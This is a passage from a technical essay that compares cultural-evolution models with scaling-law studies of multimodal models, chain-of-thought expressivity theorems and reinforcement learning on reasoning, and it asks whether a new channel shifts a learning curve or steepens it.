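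w̄ · Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E_w(Δz)

Here z is a trait, such as how predictable a person's songs are, and w is the number of learners that person influences. The left side is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next, multiplied by the average influence w̄. The covariance on the right measures selection, and is positive if people with more of the trait tend to influence more learners. The last term is the average change learners make to the trait when they copy it, weighted by each person's influence.

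In genetics the last term is usually close to zero, because DNA copying is accurate and mutations arise regardless of whether they are useful. But people forget details, fix mistakes and change things on purpose. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, each learning from five others. Songs became simpler when learners preferred simple songs, when they chose teachers at random but forgot the difficult parts, and even when they preferred complex songs, because forgetting outweighed the preference. Complexity fell along almost the same curve in all three cases.

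Tools may have improved steadily through selection among practices, which would mean that culture acted as a second evolutionary search. People may instead have improved each practice as they learned it, in which case more of the improvement came from individual brains. Steady improvement alone doesn't show which happened. Telling them apart requires records of who learned from whom, which archaeologists rarely have.

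Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, a preprint, offer a way to compare the speeds of cultural and genetic change without assuming, as Pope does, that one brain update is worth one generation of selection. They use

ΔZ = h²S / G

where ΔZ is the rate at which a trait changes, h² is how heritable it is, S is the strength of selection, and G is the time from learning or inheriting something to passing it on. If heritability and selection are equal and a genetic generation lasts 20 years, culture reaches Pope's 126,000-fold advantage only if people pass on what they learn within about 1.4 hours. News can travel that fast, but complex skills cannot. Singh and colleagues cite a New Guinea village where the highest skill in making stone adzes may take ten years or more to achieve. At ten years per transmission, culture would be only twice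 as fast as genes, unless it also has stronger selection or higher heritability. Waring and Wood think it often does, but the formula gives no support for one large multiplier that applies to all of culture.

### The long wait for rapid progress

The earliest known stone tools are 3.3 million years old. Waring and Wood (2021), in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, report that early humans' stone tools then barely changed for nearly 2 million years, before growing more complex at an accelerating rate. They attribute the standstill to genetic limits on the capacity for culture. If they are right, brains had to improve before culture could progress faster.

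However, genes cannot easily explain the delay that followed. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, but people began farming only about 12,000 years ago and writing several thousand years after that. At 20 years a generation, about 14,400 generations passed before farming. If a new brain made people generally intelligent at the start, most of its effect on technology came very late, which again points to accumulated culture.

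The delay also counts against a simple version of Pope's account. In the small model of accumulating knowledge, growth of 1% a generation builds an enormous stock within 20,000 years, so early *Homo sapiens* should have reached that point more than a quarter of a million years before farming. Either knowledge grew far more slowly than this for most of human history, or people repeatedly lost what they had learned, as small groups might when their best toolmakers died.

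Cannell's feedback between population and invention explains the delay better. Suppose population grows in inverse proportion to the time left before his extrapolated singularity in 2047. It would then have risen only about 25-fold between 300,000 and 12,000 years ago, and about 570-fold since. A process can therefore follow one smooth rule throughout its history and still look like a long standstill followed by an explosion. But the curve doesn't show what caused the acceleration, and many kinds of feedback would produce a similar shape.

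Kulveit's account is also consistent with a long delay, since cultural practices may have spread too poorly to build on one another until a late change brought them above his threshold. A richer language, larger groups or more contact between groups could have done this. His account does not specify a date, so the delay does not test it. Kline and Boyd point out that groups with similar mental abilities can leave very different archaeological records. A burst of new tools therefore does not show whether people had just acquired a better brain, a better language or more neighbours.

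The most useful missing date is when full language appeared. If it appeared shortly before technology accelerated, without much change in population or brains, the case that a new form of communication caused the acceleration would be much stronger. If people already had full language 300,000 years ago, it cannot have been enough to start rapid progress, and a slow build-up of knowledge and population would explain the record better. Speech leaves no fossils, so archaeologists have to infer its date from skulls, genes and artefacts, which can be interpreted in more than one way.

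Experiments could address some of the other questions. Bridges and colleagues suggest studying honeybees, stingless bees and tropical bumblebees, whose colonies can last for years. Researchers could teach one colony a difficult skill and see whether later workers keep it and add to it. Researchers could also give people equal exposure to a new kind of problem, teach only some of them words for its parts, and then test everyone on cases the lessons did not cover. If the words helped without adding examples or explanations, the benefit would have to come from how the learners used what they already knew.

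## What happens to scaling curves when models learn from images and sound

Researchers can train matched models with and without images to check directly whether a new channel shifts the scaling curve for ordinary text or makes it steeper.

The most informative experiments use native multimodal models, which are trained on text and images together from the start. When a developer adds vision to a finished language model, as DeepSeek did with V4-Flash, it is hard to tell which abilities came from the images and which the model already had.

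### An early formula for two media

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, proposed a scaling law for models that learn from two media at once. For equal amounts of the two, it has the form

L = (L₁ + L₂)/2 − C + A/N^a + B/D^b

L₁ and L₂ are the losses that the ordinary scaling law gives for each medium on its own. C is a lasting benefit of learning both. Where the media compete, the last two terms add to the loss, but they shrink as the model and its training data grow.

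Two media can therefore hinder each other in small models and help each other in large ones. Suppose C is 0.02, and the penalty from competition is 0.10 for a model with 1 billion parameters and shrinks with model size with an exponent of 0.3. If we ignore the data term, the penalty falls to 0.02 once the model is about 214 times larger. Beyond that size the combination does better than the separate models, so the effect changes sign even though every term in the formula is smooth.

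Khandelwal and colleagues leave out C when they predict the loss on a single medium. They argue that with unlimited text and model size, images should not change the lowest possible loss on text. The argument is reasonable for plain text, but it assumes from the start that enough text could match any gain from images.

Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models and fitted one curve to their overall loss. The exponents were 0.30 for model size and 0.34 for data, not far from the 0.34 and 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues found for text alone. Adding images therefore did not produce a very different kind of curve. But the overall loss cannot show whether images helped with text, because better predictions of captions could hide worse predictions of plain text.

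### Text, images and sound in one model

Khandelwal and colleagues measured each medium separately. They trained 268 models with 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens of text, images and sound. Each sound token covers a fortieth of a second, so the 25 billion tokens in their largest sound runs amount to about 174,000 hours of audio.

For each medium, they fitted

L = E + A/[N · exp(c(1 − h))]^α + B/[U · φ · exp(Σ v·h′)]^β

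The first bracket is the effective size of the model. N is the number of parameters, h is the medium's share of the training tokens, and c measures how much sharing the model with other media hurts this one. The second bracket is the effective data. U is the number of distinct tokens, φ accounts for the added value of repeated tokens, and each other medium contributes its share h′ times a transfer coefficient v, which is positive if that medium helps.

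| Medium | Size exponent α | Data exponent β | Extra data needed to halve the data term | Effective size when the medium is 10% of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.34 | 0.34 | 7.7 times | 66% |
| Images | 0.50 | 0.51 | 3.9 times | 47% |
| Sound | 0.32 | 0.52 | 3.8 times | 19% |

The image data includes captions, and another listing of the same fit gives a size exponent of 0.57 for images. The exponents describe how quickly a model learns each medium, not how adding another medium affects that learning. In the formula, adding a medium can only shift the curve sideways. As long as the mixture stays the same, both exponential factors are constants, so they multiply the model's size and data by the same amount at every scale.

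A good fit therefore cannot prove that the slope stays the same, although a large change would have caused visible errors. Khandelwal and colleagues fitted the formula to the five smaller model sizes, and it predicted the losses of the largest to within 2.5%. On three further runs, one with a larger model, eight of nine predictions were within 2.6%. A mild change in slope could go unnoticed at that level of accuracy.

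The transfer coefficient from images to text is −0.558. Suppose a developer trains on 1 trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens. Images make up 9.1% of the mixture, and 0.091 × −0.558 is about −0.051, so the text works as if there were about 5% less of it, or roughly 50 billion fewer tokens. At a data exponent of 0.34, losing 5% of the text raises the data term by 1.7%. For a data term the size of Chinchilla's, 0.075, that adds only about 0.001 to the loss.

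Even this small loss is uncertain. The coefficient was −0.28 when Khandelwal and colleagues fitted the five smaller model sizes, and −0.04 when they used only the two smallest. With these coefficients, the same 100 billion image tokens would cancel 25 billion and 3 billion text tokens, respectively. Removing all the transfer coefficients barely changed the average error, though it made the worst prediction somewhat worse.

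The design of the experiment probably explains part of this instability. Most runs with text and images used 100 billion tokens in total, so every image token replaced a text token. This makes it hard to separate harm done by the images from the effect of having less text. The effective-size factor also depends on the same shares of text and images, so it can absorb much of what the transfer coefficients would otherwise explain.

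Sound barely affected text or images. Its coefficients were positive, 0.146 for text and 0.130 for images, but each varied by more than its own value depending on which models Khandelwal and colleagues left out. Images interfered more with sound, with a coefficient of −0.795. Training on a mixture also reduced the effective model size more for sound than for the other two media, so a developer who cares about sound gains more from a larger model than one who cares only about text.

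The coefficient from text to images was +0.400 when the models predicted captions from pictures and −0.716 when they generated pictures from captions. In a mixture that is 90% text, image data would be worth about 1.4 times as much for the first task and about half as much for the second.

A new channel also runs out of useful data sooner than its raw token count suggests. A second pass over the same images was worth 63% of a pass over new ones, and a fifth pass only 3%. The fitted formula implies that endlessly repeating a set of images is worth at most one extra set of the same size, while the limit for sound is about 1.8 extra sets. This fits Pope's view that gains come from new information, although the architecture may account for part of the drop in value. Khandelwal and colleagues used mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks called experts,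 and they cite evidence that such models overfit repeated data more than others do.

The largest error came when Khandelwal and colleagues added images and sound to a finished text model. When they trained it on 10 billion tokens of text and 20 billion each of images and sound, its loss on text rose sharply and stayed 6.7% away from the prediction. With 40 billion tokens of text and 5 billion each of images and sound, the prediction held. A new channel can therefore do damage that a formula fitted to models trained from scratch does not capture. They expect longer training would have repaired the damage.

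### The price of adding images

*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) describes models trained on a fixed amount of text with varying amounts of image data added. The models had 71 million to 3 billion active parameters (those used for each token). They trained on 250 billion text tokens, plus image-text data equal to 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of that amount. The added data included both the pictures and the words around them, but the models learned to predict only the words.

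With a fixed text budget, average scores on 16 text tests were about the same for all four mixtures at every model size, so images did not visibly hurt text performance.

To reach the same text loss as a text-only model, a mixed model needed 4.7% more total compute at a ratio of 0.1, 9.8% more at 0.2, and 16.9% more at 0.3. If the image-text data had not helped reduce text loss, the increases would have been 10%, 20% and 30%.

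Judging by these figures, image-text data partly replaced ordinary text. At a ratio of 0.1, a mixed model needed 4.8% less text compute than the text-only model. It used the equivalent of 9.5% of the text-only model's compute on image-text data, so each unit of image-text compute saved about half a unit of text compute. The saving fell to 0.46 units at a ratio of 0.2 and 0.37 at 0.3. By this measure, image-text data added to the effective data, with diminishing returns.

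Wu and colleagues derived these figures from curves that they required to have the same exponent and floor for every mixture, so the figures measure a shift in the curve and cannot show a change in its slope. They also don't show whether the benefit came from the pictures or the accompanying words.

### Replacing the pictures with blanks

In October 2026, members of the same team tested the effect of the pictures separately from that of the words. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained matched pairs of models at six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. One model in each pair received the pictures, while the other received identical blank padding in place of every piece of every picture.

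This is a content-free control, in which the channel is present but carries no information. Both models had the same design and processed the same words in the same order. Each trained on 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion tokens of image-text data, so any difference between them comes from the content of the pictures or from chance variation between runs.

Pictures and blanks led to almost the same loss on plain text. Loss fell with compute at a fitted exponent of 0.198 in both cases, towards fitted floors of 1.829 with pictures and 1.831 with blanks. At matched size and compute, the two losses differed by between −0.095% and +0.128%, and by −0.006% on average. For a model whose loss is 0.5 above the floor, even the largest of these differences would equal the effect of only about 3% more compute at the fitted exponent.

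The pictures therefore added about zero effective data for predicting plain text. If the same holds for the very similar July models, the savings in text compute came from the words in the image-text data, not the images. This is an inference from two sets of experiments, but it suggests that the benefit attributed to pictures in earlier comparisons may have come from their captions.

On the image-text examples, by contrast, pictures helped at every compute budget, and they helped more as compute increased. Wu and colleagues measured how much higher the loss was when blanks replaced the pictures. For the most efficient model at each budget, this gap rose from 3.35% at the smallest budget to 8.09% at the largest. It grew roughly as compute to the power 0.256, which means it doubles with each 15-fold increase in compute. Doubling the number of parameters raised the gap by about 16%, and doubling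 the number of training tokens raised it by about 23%.

A growing gap looks like a steeper slope, but a lower floor can produce it too. Take two invented curves with the same exponent of 0.198, where C is compute as a multiple of the starting budget:

- with blanks, L = 2.00 + 0.50 · C^(−0.198)
- with pictures, L = 1.70 + 0.70 · C^(−0.198)

At the starting budget, the losses are 2.50 and 2.40, a gap of 4.2%. After a 24-fold increase in compute, they are 2.27 and 2.07, a gap of 9.3%. The gap more than doubles even though the exponents are the same. It would level off at about 18% as both losses approach their floors.

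In this example, the compute-equivalent gain rises much faster than the gap. At the start, the model with blanks would need about three times as much compute to match the model with pictures. After the 24-fold increase, it would need nearly 700 times as much. After a 72-fold increase, no amount would be enough, because the model with pictures would have fallen below the other's floor. A gain can therefore start out like one from more data and become impossible to match with more compute, even while both curves stay smooth.

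The real curves may behave like this, since a model that can see a picture can predict its caption more easily. But the budgets in the fit span only a factor of 24, over which the gap slightly more than doubles. That range is too narrow to distinguish a steeper exponent from a lower floor, or to show where the gap stops growing.

Pope can point to the plain-text curve, where adding a new sense left the model's learning from text unchanged. In his terms, pictures supplied information about what they showed and improved predictions where that information was relevant. Kulveit can point to the image-text examples, where larger and better-trained models got more out of the same pictures, much as the robots in Physical Intelligence's experiment could use human video only after varied pre-training. Pope can answer that larger models also get more out of the same text.

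### Better planning without pictures

The loss on image-text examples reflects both what a model learned from pictures in training and the picture it sees when it predicts the caption. To isolate the effect of training, Wu and colleagues tested models trained with and without pictures on spatial problems given entirely in text. The 15 tests, in six groups, included finding a way through a maze drawn in text and working out where a series of moves ends.

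The largest model scored 44.25% on average when trained with pictures and 39.87% when trained with blanks. The smallest models scored about 15% in both cases, so most of the spatial ability came from training a larger model on the same words rather than from pictures. The benefit of pictures did not grow steadily with model size. It was 3.6 points at 128 million parameters, zero at 340 million, and about 1.2 at both 590 million and 874 million.

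During the training of the largest model, pictures helped most consistently with locating objects (an average advantage of 2.9 points), navigation (3.0) and planning (5.2). For spatial relations, geometry and everyday physical knowledge, the average advantage was within 0.6 points of zero. Wu and colleagues suggest that the first three tasks require a model to keep track of an arrangement and update it, whereas a model can solve the others using language alone.

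The scores on these tests fluctuated too much to establish how much extra training the pictures were equivalent to. The largest model with pictures reached 38.37% after 175 billion tokens, while the one with blanks had only 36.21% after 300 billion. By that comparison, the pictures were equivalent to at least 70% more training. But the model with blanks then reached 39.87% at 325 billion tokens, above the score of the model with pictures at 300 billion, and by that comparison the pictures were equivalent to no more than 8%. Either way, the gain looks like one from more data, since the model with blanks was improving through the same range of scores.

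The planning task asked for instructions to build a tower from separate blocks, and one illegal move or an unfinished tower counted as failure. For towers of 5 to 12 blocks, models trained with pictures never succeeded at sizes up to 590 million parameters. Their success rate was 0.8% at 874 million and 16.6% at 3 billion. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with blanks also reached 13.0%, so most of the rise occurred without any picture content. The test also used all-or-nothing scoring, which produces sudden rises.

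The models failed in different ways, which was more informative than the success rate. The model with pictures wrote fewer plans that were legal but did not reach the goal (523 against 1,121), and those plans were less often too short. But it attempted an illegal move about twice as often (882 against 427), often by trying to pick up a block with another on top. It seems to have been better at keeping track of the whole tower but no better at obeying the rules. This is the best sign in these experiments that pictures changed how a model approaches a problem stated in words, though more text about building things might produce a similar pattern.

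General language ability showed no comparable gain. On 15 ordinary text tests, the largest models averaged 46.3% with pictures and 45.8% with blanks. With pictures, they scored 4.3 points higher on a test of social common sense but 4.2 points lower on a set of reasoning puzzles. Wu and colleagues trained each model only once, so differences of that size may be due to chance. The spatial gains may be too, although they persisted over much of the training.

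### Why the results for text seem to conflict

Khandelwal and colleagues found that images interfere with text, but Wu and colleagues found no harm when models were trained on the same number of text tokens. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on 520 billion text tokens alone, or on the same text plus 520 billion tokens of video, captioned images, or a mixture that also included recordings of robots moving around.

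On text like the training text, the model also trained on video predicted slightly better than the text-only one. Captioned images hurt predictions the most, though still only a little. On a less familiar collection of notes, every mixture did somewhat worse than text alone. Because raw video is also visual, Tong and colleagues suspect that the captions' wording, rather than the images, caused the harm. Models trained on the kinds of caption that differed most from ordinary web text tended to predict worse, especially on the notes.

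| Experiment | What happened to text as images were added | Does the model learn to produce images? | Result on plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Usually less text, same total | Yes, as tokens | Small harm, unstable estimate |
| Wu and colleagues, July | Same text, larger total | No | Scores about the same |
| Wu and colleagues, October | Same text, pictures or blanks | No | No effect |
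| Tong and colleagues | Same text, larger total | Yes, by removing noise | Video harmless, captions slightly harmful |

Part of the conflict arises only because the comparisons hold different things fixed. Adding images lowers text scores when the total budget is fixed, because the developer has to train on less text. It does little harm when the developer keeps the same text and uses more compute to add the images. The July experiments found both results with the same models.

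But the budget cannot fully explain the difference, because the formula of Khandelwal and colleagues already accounts for the amount of text. At a ratio of 0.1, their formula implies that images cancel about 5% of the text, while the July fit implies that image-text data reduces the text compute needed by about 5%. The difference may come from what the models were trained to predict. Khandelwal and colleagues trained theirs to predict image tokens as well as words, which takes up parameters that could otherwise be used for text. Wu and colleagues used images only as context for predicting words. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by training otherwise identical models with and without image prediction.

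The results of Tong and colleagues partly support it. Their models also learn to produce images, but each has separate layers for text and vision, so the two compete less. Replacing shared layers with separate ones lowered the model's perplexity on text from 15.93 to 15.13 (perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better). The number of parameters used per token did not change, although the total did. This is consistent with the cost coming from shared parameters rather than from anything harmful in the images.

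Studies also disagree about whether text helps models generate images. Tong and colleagues kept the amount of visual data fixed and added text, and the models got better at producing images from descriptions, but Khandelwal and colleagues found that text made this worse. The difference may be due to the separate layers, or to the encoder Tong and colleagues used to represent pictures, which other researchers had already trained on captioned images. Either way, the transfer coefficients describe a particular way of building a model and may not hold for others.

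### When more of the same data does less

Tong and colleagues also compared general data with data made for the task. They trained models to answer questions about pictures, using either 100 billion tokens of such questions or 20 billion tokens of them plus 80 billion tokens of text, video or captioned images. All three mixtures did better than questions alone, even though they contained a fifth as many question tokens.

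The same happened with navigation, where the models had to predict what a robot's camera would show after a given movement. Replacing half of the 100 billion tokens of navigation data with general data improved the results, and unlabelled video helped most. With 200 billion tokens in total, 1% of navigation data was enough to reach nearly full performance.

These results fit poorly with a narrow version of the data view, because the extra data that helped most was not about the task. They do fit Pope's own version, in which wide-ranging data produces wide-ranging ability. Narrow datasets also tend to be repetitive, so the last 80 billion tokens of questions may have added little, like the fifth pass over the same images.

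Tong and colleagues wrote the robot's movements as ordinary text, and the trained model could also follow commands in everyday language, such as "get out of the shadow!", that were unlike the movements it had trained on. Neither text nor video alone would have allowed this, because the model had to connect a written command with a visible shadow. Kulveit would expect such combinations. However, the evidence consists of selected examples, and Tong and colleagues did not measure how often the model followed such commands.

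### What the curves can and cannot resolve

Researchers have also looked inside models to see whether a new medium changes how they compute. In a mixture-of-experts model with 256 experts, Tong and colleagues found that most experts came to specialise in text, and that later layers had more vision and mixed experts. The model used nearly the same experts to interpret images as to produce them. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a model with 16 experts per layer used almost the same ones for text, images and sound. Perhaps specialisation needs a larger choice of experts. Even where it occurs, it shows how a model divides its work, not whether the model has gained a new way of reasoning.

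Exponents from different experiments are hard to compare. Tong and colleagues conclude that vision needs much more data than language for a given model size, while Khandelwal and colleagues find that both do best when size and data grow together. The exponent also depends on the fitting method. In the October experiments, the best model size for text grew as compute to the power 0.649 with pictures and 0.645 with blanks under one method, and 0.578 for both under another. The choice of method changed the exponent about 18 times as much as the pictures did, so matched pairs are better evidence than comparisons between laboratories.

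All of these models are small. By the common estimate of six calculations per active parameter per token, the largest model in the October experiments used about a hundredth of the training compute of Chinchilla, a 2022 model. The largest run by Tong and colleagues used about a sixtieth, and the largest by Khandelwal and colleagues less than a hundredth. If pictures help with plain text only in much larger models, as the 2023 formula allows, none of these models would have shown the benefit.

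## What models gain from written reasoning, tools and memory

Theorists have proved that writing out a chain of thought lets a transformer solve problems that the same transformer could not solve by answering at once. The model writes this text itself, so the gain cannot come from outside information, as it can with pictures. These proofs are the strongest support for Kulveit's view that a channel can change how a system computes, though they give little indication of how much today's models benefit.

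### Why a transformer runs out of steps

A transformer processes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer updates every token at the same time, using the results of the layer below. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, the calculation can advance only a little way per layer. A longer prompt adds tokens to process in parallel, but neither it nor more training data adds layers.

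When the model writes a token and reads it back, the token enters at the bottom layer, so the result of one pass through the network becomes part of the input to the next. A model that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore carry out at least 1,000 steps in a row. An LSTM gets a similar benefit without writing anything, because it updates a running summary with every token it reads. Developers gained a better scaling curve when they switched from LSTMs to transformers, but they gave up this kind of computation. The average loss over ordinary text would hardly reflect that change.

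### Keeping track of five cups

Suppose five cups marked A to E stand in a row and someone shuffles them many times. One shuffle might swap the first two cups, and another might move the last cup to the front. Starting from ABCDE, the swap gives BACDE and the move then gives EBACD. Doing the move first gives EABCD, and the swap then gives AEBCD. Because the order of the shuffles matters, a model can't find the final arrangement by counting how often each shuffle occurs.

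A model that writes out its reasoning can record the arrangement after each shuffle. There are 120 possible arrangements and 120 possible shuffles, so each step only requires looking up one of 14,400 entries in a table, no matter how many shuffles came before.

A model that answers immediately needs a shortcut, such as combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combining those results in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 shuffles and 20 rounds for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly, but a network with a fixed number of layers eventually has too few layers to complete them.

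Some tasks have better shortcuts. A network can find the remainder when the sum of a long list of numbers is divided by 7 by adding them all at once, because their order doesn't matter. A more elaborate shortcut works for tracking shuffles of up to four objects. Most theorists believe that none exists for five. In 1986 David Barrington proved that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in a large class called NC¹, so a shortcut for it would also give a shortcut for every other problem in the class.

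### What the theorems prove

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's abilities depend on how much it may write before answering. Very short notes add little. If it can write about as many steps as its input has tokens, it can track the cups, or do anything else that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do in one pass over its input. If the number of steps can grow as any power of the input length, it can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve within the same limit on steps, and no others.

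To state this exactly, let n be the length of the input and t(n) the number of written steps. CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with that many steps. Then

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

where ⊆ means "is contained in". TIME(t(n)) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. SPACE(t(n) + log n) is the set it can solve with about that many cells of memory. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that a Turing machine can imitate the transformer in about t(n)² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

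| Written steps | Example for an input of 1,000 tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰, which probably leaves out the cups |
| Proportional to log n | About 10 | Only problems in L, which need very little memory |
| Proportional to n | About 1,000 | All regular languages, which include the cups |
| Any power of n | 1 million, if the power is 2 | Exactly the problems in P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time |

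TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve when some of their gates take a majority vote. The claim that a transformer can't track the cups without writing depends on TC⁰ being smaller than NC¹, which nobody has proved.

The results about what a transformer can do also assume an idealised network. Its attention spreads evenly over only the tokens it selects, it cannot attend to the current token, and it normalises its internal values slightly more flexibly than usual. The results about what a transformer cannot do don't require these features. Both sets of results assume numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length.

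Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, studied networks with a fixed precision, which is closer to real hardware. Without written steps, such a network can't even tell whether a long enough string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. This result needs no unproven conjecture. With T written steps, the network can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can:

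SIZE[T(n)] ⊆ CoT[T(n), log n, 1]

Here SIZE[T(n)] is the set of problems that circuits of about T(n) gates can solve. The log n means that the network's internal vectors grow with the logarithm of the input length, and the 1 means that precision is fixed. In the proof, each written token is the output of one gate. Attention fetches the gate's two inputs from earlier in the text, the network computes the output, and writing it down makes it available to later gates. One weakness is that the theorem allows a different network for every input length, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal use one network for all lengths.

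The proof by Li and colleagues also explains why very short notes add so little. If a model writes 10 tokens and each is either 0 or 1, there are 1,024 possible notes. A somewhat wider network could try all of them in parallel and keep the consistent one. With 1,000 tokens there are about 10^301 possible notes, and no network could be wide enough to try them all.

### The same information without rereading

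Written steps could help simply because a network trained on worked solutions gets more correct information than one trained only on final answers. The gain would then be like one from more data. Li and colleagues tested this with a control they called "hint". The network had to produce the intermediate answers during training but could not read them back as input, so it learned from the same information without being able to use its written steps.

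Being able to read back their own written steps helped networks most on the kind of task where theory predicts it should. On shuffles of five objects, only networks with this ability did well. The others mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5, although training runs supplied up to 64 million fresh examples. Adding numbers and taking the remainder after division by 7 can be done in parallel, and shallow networks given hints did adequately on inputs of moderate length.

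These networks were small, and each learned a single artificial task. Li and colleagues also gave the writing networks the correct earlier steps and checked whether they predicted every later one, instead of letting them write the whole solution. But this made the test slightly harder, because a network that got one step wrong would fail even if its final answer was right.

They also cite an earlier experiment in which a language model wrote a row of dots before answering, one for each token the solution would have needed. It did no better than when it answered directly. The dots are a content-free control, like the blank padding Wu and colleagues used in place of pictures.

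### What the theorems leave out

The theorems describe what a network could do with suitable parameters. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that the positive results don't show that training will find those parameters. The negative results apply to trained networks too, since a network can't learn to do what no setting of its parameters would allow.

Extra layers can substitute for written steps when inputs have a fixed maximum length. If combining pairs of shuffles took two layers per round, a 40-layer network could in principle handle about a million shuffles. The gain from writing is impossible to match with extra layers only if inputs can be arbitrarily long. Training a deep enough network may still not be possible. In experiments by Li and colleagues, networks without written steps either needed great depth or failed at every depth tried.

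Other problems have no such shortcut. One example is repeated squaring, in which each number is squared and divided by 101, and the remainder becomes the next number. Starting from 3, the sequence runs 3, 9, 81, 97, 16, 54. Cryptographers conjecture that for suitably chosen divisors, nobody can do a thousand squarings much faster than one after another, however many processors they use. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) notes that a transformer that answers immediately would need layers in proportion to the number of steps.

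The theorems also assume that the model makes no mistakes. In practice, errors compound, as they did in the ten-step problems. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 1,000 steps without error 37% of the time, and one that is right 99.99% of the time does so 90% of the time. Rereading makes a long calculation possible, but the model can complete it reliably only once its accuracy on each step is high enough. The same jump in capability can therefore come from both the new ability to reread and gradual improvement in accuracy that crosses a threshold.

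### How much ordinary compute reasoning is worth

Researchers quantify the benefit with compute-equivalent gain, the measure that Gundlach and colleagues applied to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues used it to compare techniques that developers apply after a model's main training, such as prompting methods and tools.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) applies it to OpenAI's o1, the first model marketed for its reasoning. OpenAI trained o1 to write long chains of thought, probably starting from its existing model GPT-4o and adding less than 20% to the training compute. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and pre-training compute of earlier GPT models. It used the curve to estimate how much compute a model without reasoning training would need to match o1, then divided that by GPT-4o's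 compute.

On a test of PhD-level science questions, the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute about 9-fold. Across several tests and pairs of models, including two from Anthropic, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the estimate Gundlach and colleagues cite, a tenfold gain equals about a year and seven months of growth.

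Much of that range reflects poor data. Epoch AI had few models to fit and had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. It also ignored other improvements in pre-training, which could make the estimate too low. The test questions may have leaked into the training data.

The compute-equivalent gain counts only training compute, although part of the benefit comes from using more compute when the model runs. Epoch AI attributes the gain about equally to reasoning training and longer thinking, so each would contribute a factor of about 3 to a gain of 10. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and its extended thinking mode multiplied this by another 10 to 20. A user might therefore pay for 20 to 60 times as many tokens per answer.

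The benefit also varied by task. It was large in mathematics, where a program can check answers during training, but close to zero on about 10% of the tests. Reasoning models gained little at writing fiction or guessing a photograph's location. Written reasoning seems to help most on tasks that need what it provides, just as pictures helped models predict captions but not plain text.

A finite compute-equivalent gain doesn't prove that the gain is like one from more data. On a test made up only of very long shuffles, the gain might not be finite, because no amount of training would let the old model pass. Most tests mix such problems with others that a model can solve by recalling facts, so the average gain is finite.

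### Does training add reasoning or bring it out?

Developers usually train reasoning models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches the model new reasoning or makes it more reliable at reasoning it could already do.

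Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue for the second answer. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Models trained with RLVR did better on the first attempt than their base models (the same models before RLVR), but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

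Training can raise a model's score on the first attempt while lowering its score over many attempts. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance per attempt of solving each of 100 hard problems. It scores 1% on the first attempt and 92% with 256 attempts. If training then raises the chance to 50% on half of the problems and cuts it to zero on the rest, the first-attempt score rises to 25%, while the score with 256 attempts falls to 50%.

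Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, so Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest school-level problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems.

Training on another model's solutions did extend what a model could solve. A smaller model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, did better than its base model however many attempts both were given. Pope would expect this, because the stronger model supplied better training data, whereas reinforcement learning gave the models only feedback on their own work.

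That verdict carries very little information. In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 problems, sampling eight solutions to each. A single pass yields 16,000 right-or-wrong verdicts, or at most 2 kilobytes, about as much as a page of text. Over many passes, the model's first-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%. Like the locked-up mathematicians, the model produced the material itself and gained from sorting good attempts from bad ones.

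In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept that pass@k often falls but dispute what it means. Developers typically sample eight solutions per problem. If one of the eight is right, the estimated chance of success per attempt is 1/8, and at that rate the model is almost certain to solve the problem within 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it makes the model's solutions less varied, which can lower the score on other problems. A model may therefore gain new abilities even as its overall pass@k falls.

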